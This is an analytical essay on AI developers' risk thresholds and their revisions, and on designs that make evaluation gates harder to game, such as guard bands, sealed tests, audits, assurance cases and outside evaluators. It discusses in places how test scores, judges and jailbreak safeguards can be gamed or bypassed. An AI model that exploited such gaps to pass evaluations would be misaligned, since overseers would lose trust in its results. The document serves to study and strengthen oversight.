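In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed the number from its cyber threshold. The old threshold was a model that could cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. The new one is a model that gives enough help with such attacks "for additional expected harm at severe scale". The company said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest measures. The new wording is closer to what people care about, but harder for outsiders to check because the company doesn't put a figure on "severe".

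Anterola and colleagues also argue that developers across the industry chose their thresholds ad hoc, with little justification, and often rely on private tests, so outsiders can't tell whether a model has crossed one. They say this lets a company adopt a weaker threshold while appearing to keep the same promise as its competitors, which puts pressure on them to weaken theirs too.

### Comparing thresholds by expected harm

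To make the cyber thresholds comparable, Anterola and colleagues convert them into expected harm. For each type of attack,

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the average harm from a success. The harm a model adds is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it, summed over all types of attack.

Suppose criminals attempt one type of attack 10,000 times a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $100 million. If a model raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 2%, the expected harm rises to $300 million, so the model adds $200 million.

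The final step multiplies this by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a public service, lower for access limited to approved users, and possibly higher for a model anyone can download and modify. If a factor of 0.2 for approved users reduces the added harm from $200 million to $40 million, a developer with a limit of $100 million could offer the model to approved users but not to the public.

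For an attack with several stages, P is the product of the chances of success at each stage, given success at the earlier ones. Modest improvements at each stage can therefore raise P substantially. If a model raises the chance of success at each of five stages from 80% to 90%, the chance that the whole attack succeeds rises from 33% to 59%.

Anterola and colleagues call their inputs illustrative and don't intend the calculation to decide releases. Their evidence is weakest on how much restricting access reduces harm. In the example, raising the factor for approved users from 0.2 to 0.6 would increase the added harm to $120 million and reverse the decision.

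Even the current level of harm is uncertain. One estimate puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. A limit set at 1% of current harm would be $5 billion using the worldwide estimate and $166 million using the FBI figure. The researchers behind the worldwide estimate found too little evidence to propose any number for biological weapons.

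The method still requires judgement, but it reveals differences that are hard to see in the companies' wording. OpenAI's threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on the resulting harm. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's, for example if few attackers could get access to it.

Anthropic had no cyber threshold. Version 2.2 of its policy had listed cyber attacks as a danger whose threshold was "not clear at present", and version 3.0 dropped the category without settling the question. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had related results on cyber tests but faced different policy consequences, because OpenAI's framework contained a threshold that such results could cross, while any restriction on Mythos Preview had to come from a decision outside Anthropic's thresholds.

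Anthropic had still not adopted a cyber threshold in version 3.4, and its August 2026 Risk Report did not treat cyber attacks as a separate threat. Mowshowitz understands the argument that they may not be catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks the company needs to deal with them anyway. Anthropic did cite cyber incidents when it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

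### Are developers weakening their thresholds?

Khlaaf and Myers West, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), argue that talk of an AI arms race is lowering safety standards. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. They contrast AI with nuclear power, where the engineer Chauncey Starr helped create modern risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr thought experts in a democracy should estimate risks and leave society to decide how much to accept. He suggested limiting deaths from nuclear power to about 100 a year per million people, a risk similar to those of everyday life.

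AI companies, by contrast, both estimate the risk and choose how much is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West expect a race to the bottom, in which each developer cites its rivals as a reason for accepting more danger. They focus mainly on military AI and wrote before Anthropic's rewrite, but the rewrite fits their argument because Anthropic gave competition as the reason for making its commitments less binding.

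Anthropic's policy already included this idea before 2026. A footnote in version 2.2 allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. In that case, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI also considers other developers' actions when it assesses the risk from its own models.

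The opposing view is that the early thresholds were guesses and needed correcting. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and operate independently. In October 2024, the company reduced this threshold to a checkpoint that would prompt more testing. It said it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the danger, and now believed the abilities it had specified didn't justify the stronger safeguards.

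The 1,000-fold figure was also partly a guess. Anthropic had multiplied yearly growth in computing power (4.2 times), algorithmic efficiency (2.8 times) and improvements made after training (3 times), and labelled the last an informal estimate. There was no special reason to keep the threshold fixed, since changing that estimate from 3 to 2 would lower it from about 1,200-fold to about 550-fold.

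Some corrections also made the rules easier to meet. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold buffer, a kind of guard band, in effective compute between tested models and a threshold. Anthropic found that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish that buffer, and that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. The 2024 revision dropped the fixed buffer, because the company couldn't predict abilities precisely enough to set one, and extended the interval to six months to allow better testing. Both reasons are plausible, but Anthropic had also just failed to meet both requirements.

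The guesswork argument therefore explains fairly well why the AI research and weapons thresholds were reworded. It doesn't explain why Anthropic stopped promising to meet the strongest safeguards on its own. Anthropic based that change on a prediction about competitors, not on finding that the dangers were smaller.

Mowshowitz accepts that developers must sometimes loosen their rules, since otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones, but he wants a much higher bar for doing so, especially when a model is about to cross a threshold. He expects that developers will rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He argues that they should honour it even then, because a commitment is useful only if they keep it when it is inconvenient.

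### A record that outsiders could check

Anthropic publishes its old policies, marked-up comparisons for most revisions, and a log of its reasons for the changes. Outsiders can easily see what changed, but they also need to know which test results the company had when it made each change.

In February 2026, for example, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy on the same day that it began using Mythos Preview internally. Commenters in a forum thread by joanv wondered whether using the model would have broken the old policy, which can't be determined from the dates alone. One replied that if Anthropic had wanted to keep Mythos Preview out of that month's Risk Report, it could have started using the model a day later.

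A more useful record would include:

- the date when someone first proposed the revision, and who approved it
- all relevant test results available by then, including those for unreleased models
- a judgement of whether each of those models would cross the old threshold and the new one
- the evidence for the change, and an estimate of what keeping the old threshold would have cost

If Mythos Preview fell below both versions of every threshold, the rewrite could not have been what allowed its release. If it crossed an old threshold but not the new one, an outsider would look for evidence that the old one was stricter than the danger warranted. Without such evidence, cost or competition would be the likelier explanation for the change. A company could still loosen a threshold years before any model approached it, so the record would be most informative about changes made close to a release.

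Outside reviewers can see some of this information. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had access to five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its February report. It also received a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

Under version 3.4, however, Anthropic must commission a full outside review only if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version omits important information. Making that threshold harder to cross also postpones compulsory review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can request a review sooner, but Mowshowitz reports that it did not request one for the August report.

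## Which designs make a gate harder to game, and what do they cost?

The bank can redesign its gate so that luck, retries and shortcuts do less to raise the chance of passing. Each change takes time, costs money or rejects more good versions, and none stops every kind of gaming.

### Guard bands

JCGM 106, a 2012 guide from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, explains how to decide whether an item meets a limit when the measurement is inexact. The inspector makes the pass mark stricter than the limit by a margin called a guard band, commonly twice the standard uncertainty of the measurement. With this margin, an item exactly at the limit has about a 2.3% chance of passing if errors are normally distributed.

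Suppose the bank wants a true accuracy of at least 90% and tests each version on 500 questions. The standard uncertainty is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or 1.34 percentage points. The guard band is twice that, or 2.7 points, so a version must now get 464 questions right instead of 450.

| True accuracy | Chance of passing at 450 | Chance of passing at 464 |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 9% | Under 0.1% |
| 90% | 54% | 2% |
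| 93% | Over 99% | 61% |
| 95% | Almost 100% | 99% |

The guard band nearly eliminates lucky passes, but it rejects a version with a true accuracy of 93% about 39% of the time. With 2,000 questions, the band shrinks to 1.3 points and that version almost always passes.

A guard band allows only for random error. If a more confident tone adds five points to every score, a version with a true accuracy of 88% will average 93% and pass about 61% of the time.

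With a capability threshold, the margin goes below the line, so the developer acts before a model reaches it. The blog post *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* gives three reasons for this buffer: testers may have failed to bring out the model's full ability, the developer may need months of warning, and better techniques may later get more out of the same model. None of these has a standard formula, unlike the error on 500 questions. Anthropic has dropped the fixed buffer it once used.

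### Sealed and rotating tests

In a sealed test, someone outside the team holds the questions, runs each version and reports only whether it passed. Because the team never sees the questions, it can't tune the assistant to them, and a limit on attempts caps the chance of passing by luck. A version with a true accuracy of 88% has at most a 28% chance of passing the ordinary gate in three attempts. With the guard band, the chance is about 0.1%. The Ladder and the reusable holdout would let the team learn more from each attempt, but they need far more test data.

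Secrecy also hides mistakes, because a team that never sees the questions can't point out an error in the answer key or learn from a bare "fail" what to fix. The bank's operators could ask an independent reviewer to hear appeals, and could publish questions after retiring them. Keeping the questions secret is harder when the developer runs the model on its own computers, because its logs will then contain the questions.

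Replacing questions regularly limits the damage from leaks, but the new questions may be harder or easier. If a new set is two points harder, an assistant with a true accuracy of 91% on the old questions has a 26% chance of scoring at least 90%, down from 81%. The bank could compare the sets by running an older version of the assistant on both, but with 500 questions in each, it could measure the difference only to within about 3.5 points. To be more precise, it would have to run several older versions or keep some questions in both sets, and questions that stay in use longer are more likely to leak.

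### Separate thresholds instead of an average

Averaging scores across criteria lets a strong result on one make up for a dangerous weakness on another, as it did for the legal-evidence system that Komarla and Szymanski tested. A separate minimum for each criterion prevents this and makes it harder to pass the gate by improving only the easiest criteria.

Each extra minimum increases the chance of rejecting a good system. If a good assistant has a 95% chance of meeting each of nine minimums, and the errors are independent, it meets all nine only 63% of the time. The bank could limit this by setting strict minimums only for faults that no other strength can offset, such as wrong fees, and having staff review the other scores together. Separate minimums also don't protect qualities that aren't measured, and a team may do just enough to meet each one.

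### Graded consequences

With a single cutoff at 90%, one more correct answer either decides whether customers see the new version or has no effect. The bank could instead show the version to no customers if it scores 86% or less, to all of them if it scores 96% or more, and to a proportionate share in between. Within that range, each additional correct answer out of 500 would extend the version to another 2% of customers, so a team just below 90% would have no special reason to look for a shortcut.

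The drawback is that a version scoring 88%, which the old gate would have blocked, now reaches 20% of customers. A version scoring 92%, which the old gate would have allowed for all customers, reaches only 60%. Some releases also can't be staged this way, such as publishing an open-weight model, which makes it available to everyone at once.

A simpler form of grading uses two thresholds. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of British nuclear power. The regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those figures, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. This makes small changes in an estimate matter less, but the regulator has to judge what is practicable.

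### Responding less to a score that people can inflate

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, give a mathematical reason for softening the response to a score. In their model, a decision-maker wants to match a decision to each candidate's true quality but sees only a score:

score = quality + m × β × gaming ability

Here β is how strongly the decision responds to the score, and m is how easily candidates can inflate the score. Candidates inflate the score more when it matters more to the decision. Some are better at this than others, so the score also becomes less informative about quality.

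In their worked example, quality and gaming ability are unrelated and vary equally, and m is 1. The errors below follow from their formula, assuming the decision-maker corrects for average inflation.

| Rule | Response to a one-point rise in score (β) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score | 0 | 1.00 |
| Trust the score as if nobody gamed it | 1 | 1.00 |
| Refit the rule until it stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
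| Commit to the best response | 0.59 | 0.29 |

In this example, trusting the score completely is no better than ignoring it. A decision-maker who notices the inflation will refit the rule to the new scores, candidates will adjust again, and the process can settle at β = 0.68. At that point the rule fits the scores as well as possible, so lowering β slightly barely worsens the fit. But it also reduces gaming, which makes the scores more informative, so the best β is below 0.68.

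Lowering the response to scores from 0.68 to 0.59 reduces the error by only about 9%, and only if the decision-maker can commit to 0.59. Once candidates have adjusted to 0.59, their scores would justify a response of 0.74. If they expect the decision-maker to switch to 0.74, they will inflate their scores more. Competition makes commitment even harder. For example, a college that deliberately underuses test results may lose good students to colleges that use them fully.

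The conclusion can reverse if the work of raising the score is valuable in itself. A college may want students who are good at studying for tests, and a firm may benefit directly from the extra output. Frankel and Kartik also consider only linear rules, so their result doesn't show where to put a threshold. But it suggests giving less weight to metrics that are easier to manipulate. The bank should rely more on a check of fees against its price list than on a judge that favours a confident tone.

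### Making bad bets unprofitable

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to deter weak candidates from applying, whereas the designs so far try to stop them from passing. In its example, a drug company pays $10 million for a trial that leads to approval 5% of the time if the drug is ineffective and 80% of the time if it is effective. The company knows whether its drug works, but the regulator doesn't.

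If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug can expect to earn 5% of that, or $5 million, and lose $5 million overall, so it has no reason to apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company can expect a profit of $40 million, so it applies. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be ineffective.

Lowering the error rate from 5% to 0.5% makes the ineffective drug unprofitable again, with an expected loss of $5 million. In general, weak candidates stay away if

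chance that a weak candidate passes × reward for passing ≤ cost of applying

If a trial costs $10 million and approval is worth $1 billion, an ineffective drug's chance of approval must be no more than 1%. The usual significance level does not depend on the size of the reward. Bates and colleagues argue that companies could exploit some FDA pathways for very profitable types of drugs.

The condition also discourages retries, provided that each attempt costs the full amount. Suppose an outside company earns $200,000 if its assistant passes the bank's original gate of 57 correct answers in 60 tests. An assistant with a true pass rate of 90% has a 14% chance of passing the gate, so each attempt is worth about $27,000 on average. With a fee of $30,000 per attempt, the company would lose money on average by trying repeatedly. Without a fee, another attempt may cost almost nothing, because an AI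 test is far cheaper to run than a drug trial.

High fees and strict significance levels can also keep good candidates out, especially small companies that can't afford to lose the fee. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) therefore models a regulator that chooses its significance level to minimise a combination of false approvals and false rejections, while companies decide whether to apply. The deterrent works only if candidates know roughly how good their product is, because a company that wrongly believes its drug works will still apply.

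Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, extend the idea to evidence that builds up over time. They use a running measure of evidence for which an ineffective product has at most a 1-in-a chance of ever reaching level a. The regulator can attach a reward to each of several levels, as long as the rewards, each divided by its level, add up to no more than the cost of applying. For a $10 million trial, this schedule would qualify:

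| Evidence level | Extra reward on reaching it | Most that an ineffective drug can expect from it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $40 million | $4 million |
| 100 | $300 million | $3 million |
| 1,000 | $3 billion | $3 million |

Even if the company looks at the results at any time and stops when it likes, an ineffective drug has no expected profit. This combines graded consequences with protection against stopping at a lucky moment. But in practice, a regulator would have to control how much a company earns at each level, for instance by limiting which patients can get the drug.

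### Random audits and the power to withdraw

An audit checks some answers far more thoroughly than the gate can. If the bank chooses those answers at random, a company running the assistant can't limit its honest work to the answers that will be audited. Suppose the company earns 10 cents for each answer shown, and the bank audits one in 200. To make faking a pass unprofitable, the bank must take back the fee and charge a penalty of more than $19.90 for each fake it finds. If auditors recognise only half the fakes, the penalty must exceed $39.90.

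Suppose auditors check a random 500 of the 100,000 answers an assistant gives each year. If 1% of answers have a serious fault, the auditors are 99% likely to find at least one. If only 0.1% do, the chance falls to 39%, so random audits are a poor way to find rare serious faults. Their advantage over staged tests is that they show how the assistant behaves with real customers, when it has no test to recognise.

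The prospect of an audit can change behaviour. In a field experiment published in 2007, the economist Benjamin Olken found that missing spending on Indonesian village road projects fell by about eight percentage points when officials raised the chance of an audit from 4% to 100%. Randomness in the decision itself can also help. Frankel and Kartik cite theoretical work by Braverman and Garg (2019), who argue that random allocation can make decisions more accurate and reduce the effort people waste on manipulation. But random allocation means treating equally good candidates differently, which a bank or regulator may find hard to defend.

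A false pass does less harm if the bank can withdraw the version. Suppose a version passed at 90% but is only 84% accurate with customers. The bank would need to check about 310 answers for a 90% chance of detecting the drop, which would take about six days at 50 answers a day. By then, customers would have received about 100 more wrong answers than the bank planned for. That may be tolerable for questions about fees, but not for a model that helps someone build a weapon. A developer also can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

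The decision to withdraw needs its own trigger, which people can also game, for example by recording serious complaints as minor ones. The EU's AI Act requires incident reporting and monitoring after release for high-risk systems. Gasser and colleagues ask what regulators should do when this monitoring becomes predictable. They also cite a March 2026 NIST report that found monitoring after release much less developed than testing before release.

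### The case for numbers

With a fixed number, developers know in advance what they must achieve, outsiders can compare them, and a regulator has something definite to enforce. Koessler and colleagues add that a risk limit discourages a company from deciding, after the fact, that whatever risk its new model carries is acceptable.

They compare thresholds based on computing power, ability and risk. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, so they would use it only to choose which models need closer examination. Risk is closest to what people care about, but estimates of it are still unreliable. They therefore recommend using a risk threshold to help set a capability threshold:

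1. Decide how much risk is acceptable, such as the largest tolerable rise in the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage.
2. Map the ways in which a model could lead to that harm.
3. Estimate the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back down.
4. Make that ability the capability threshold, and require those safeguards once a model reaches it.

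Koessler and colleagues want the risk threshold to inform the decision without settling it, partly because a strict limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. If a company's limit is a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster and its honest estimate is 3 in 10,000, it can pay for better safeguards or find a reason to lower the estimate to 1 in 10,000. Lowering the estimate is much cheaper, and outsiders would struggle to prove the new figure wrong. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the limit, but a regulator's limit would not remove this incentive if the company still produced the estimate.

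Participants at a meeting during the 2025 AI Action Summit warned against copying the limits used in nuclear power and aviation, according to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Advanced AI systems keep changing, have many uses and have caused too few recorded incidents to calculate a failure rate. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it. That is a good reason to start work on AI limits now, but not to copy aviation's one-in-a-billion limit, which is based on its accident record. The OECD also reports a concern that precise probabilities can hide the value judgements behind them. It lists how to make thresholds harder to game as an open question.

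### The case for safety arguments

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, favour an assurance case, which is a structured safety argument. The developer states a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims that together prove it, and supports each with evidence. Any reviewer can attach a doubt, called a defeater, to any step. The developer must refute each doubt or openly accept it as a remaining risk before the case is complete.

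The bank's main claim might be that its assistant rarely quotes customers a wrong fee, supported by a score of 96% on 500 questions. A reviewer could object that the judge rewards a confident tone, or that few of the questions concern overdrafts. The bank would then have to have people mark the answers and add more overdraft questions. With only a 95% threshold, the assistant would have passed without anyone raising either objection.

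Bloomfield and Rushby also ask whether the same evidence would appear if the claim were false. A judge that favors confident answers could give 96% to an inaccurate assistant, so the score adds little support until the bank has ruled that out. In their view, the usual AI tests, such as attempts to provoke harmful answers, justify very little confidence because nobody understands in detail how the models work. They suggest putting a simpler, well-tested safeguard around the model, much as a nuclear plant has a separate protection system.

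A reviewer with the right to record a doubt might have questioned the 737 MAX's reliance on a single sensor. But someone still has to think of the doubt, and writing and reviewing a full case takes far more skilled work than comparing a score with 95%.

### How people game judgement

Bloomfield and Rushby regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main dangers in safety arguments. A developer can present favourable evidence, leave out doubts and choose a sympathetic reviewer. If each reviewer has a 20% chance of accepting a weak case, a developer that quietly approaches five has a 67% chance of finding at least one who accepts it. Approaching several reviewers creates the same problem as retrying a test, but there is no recorded score to reveal it.

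Anthropic's safety policy relies heavily on judgement. The company set out part of its February 2026 Risk Report as numbered claims with supporting evidence, which makes the reasoning easier to challenge. But Mowshowitz objects that a policy that is built on flexibility and a "strong argument", and that the company can rewrite at any time, ultimately depends on trust. The blog post *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* criticizes safety reports across the industry and calls for "hard accountability".

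Gasser and colleagues would keep numerical measures but use several at once and set time limits on them. For a hiring system, they suggest separate measures of how well it identifies suitable candidates, whether it selects different groups at equal rates, and whether it still performs well on new data. Each major evaluation framework would have an expiry date, after which its benchmarks would be invalid unless reviewers had confirmed that they still measured what they should. They would also use evaluators with different incentives, because a company would find it harder to influence all of them.

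An expiry date on a threshold forces a review even if nobody has noticed a problem. It also makes the rules less predictable and gives companies a regular chance to lobby for easier ones. Keeping the old threshold in force until reviewers approve a replacement could reduce that risk, but a test that no longer works well would then stay in use for longer.

### Floors and outside evaluators

A gate can reject systems that score low and send those that score high to reviewers, who decide whether to approve them. This is safer than letting a score approve a system outright, because a developer that games the score still has to persuade the reviewers. It is also slower, and a good system can be wrongly rejected at either stage.

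The research nonprofit FAR.AI proposed a floor of this kind in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its Minimal Standard for Safeguards describes known types of attack that a leading model should resist, using only defences other developers already use. Across the four models FAR.AI tested, the estimated cost of reliably getting past the safeguards varied more than a hundredfold. A model that falls short of the standard is clearly behind its peers, but FAR.AI stresses that meeting it does not certify a model as secure.

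FAR.AI kept some of its attacks secret and plans to raise the standard over time, which makes it harder for developers to prepare only for the published version. The standard still has a cut-off. An attack counts as a general way past the safeguards in a subject area only if it works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests there, so a developer could improve its result by reducing an attack's success rate from 76% to 74%. Basing the minimum standard on existing defences makes it achievable, but what the industry already does may not be enough.

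In its November 2026 advice on safety evaluations, Anthropic distinguishes a model's tendency to cause harm from its abilities, and warns that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means only that it scored better on tests someone built. In separate guidance, Anthropic recommends comparing automated graders with human experts and publishing how often they agree, using a different model as the judge, and reading a sample of transcripts by hand. Clinicians and other specialists should help with borderline cases. These checks would catch many of the judge errors described earlier, but they are voluntary, and the developer still decides what to do about the results.

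Outside evaluators could make such decisions harder to game. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims, which would bring outside doubts into the developer's own argument. Apollo warns that the work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

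Publishing test results puts pressure on a developer but doesn't stop a release. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that developers answer to a government agency with the authority to act on test results. The agency would also need enough expertise to challenge those results. The FAA, for example, had legal authority over the 737 MAX but didn't clearly understand MCAS, part of the plane's flight-control software.
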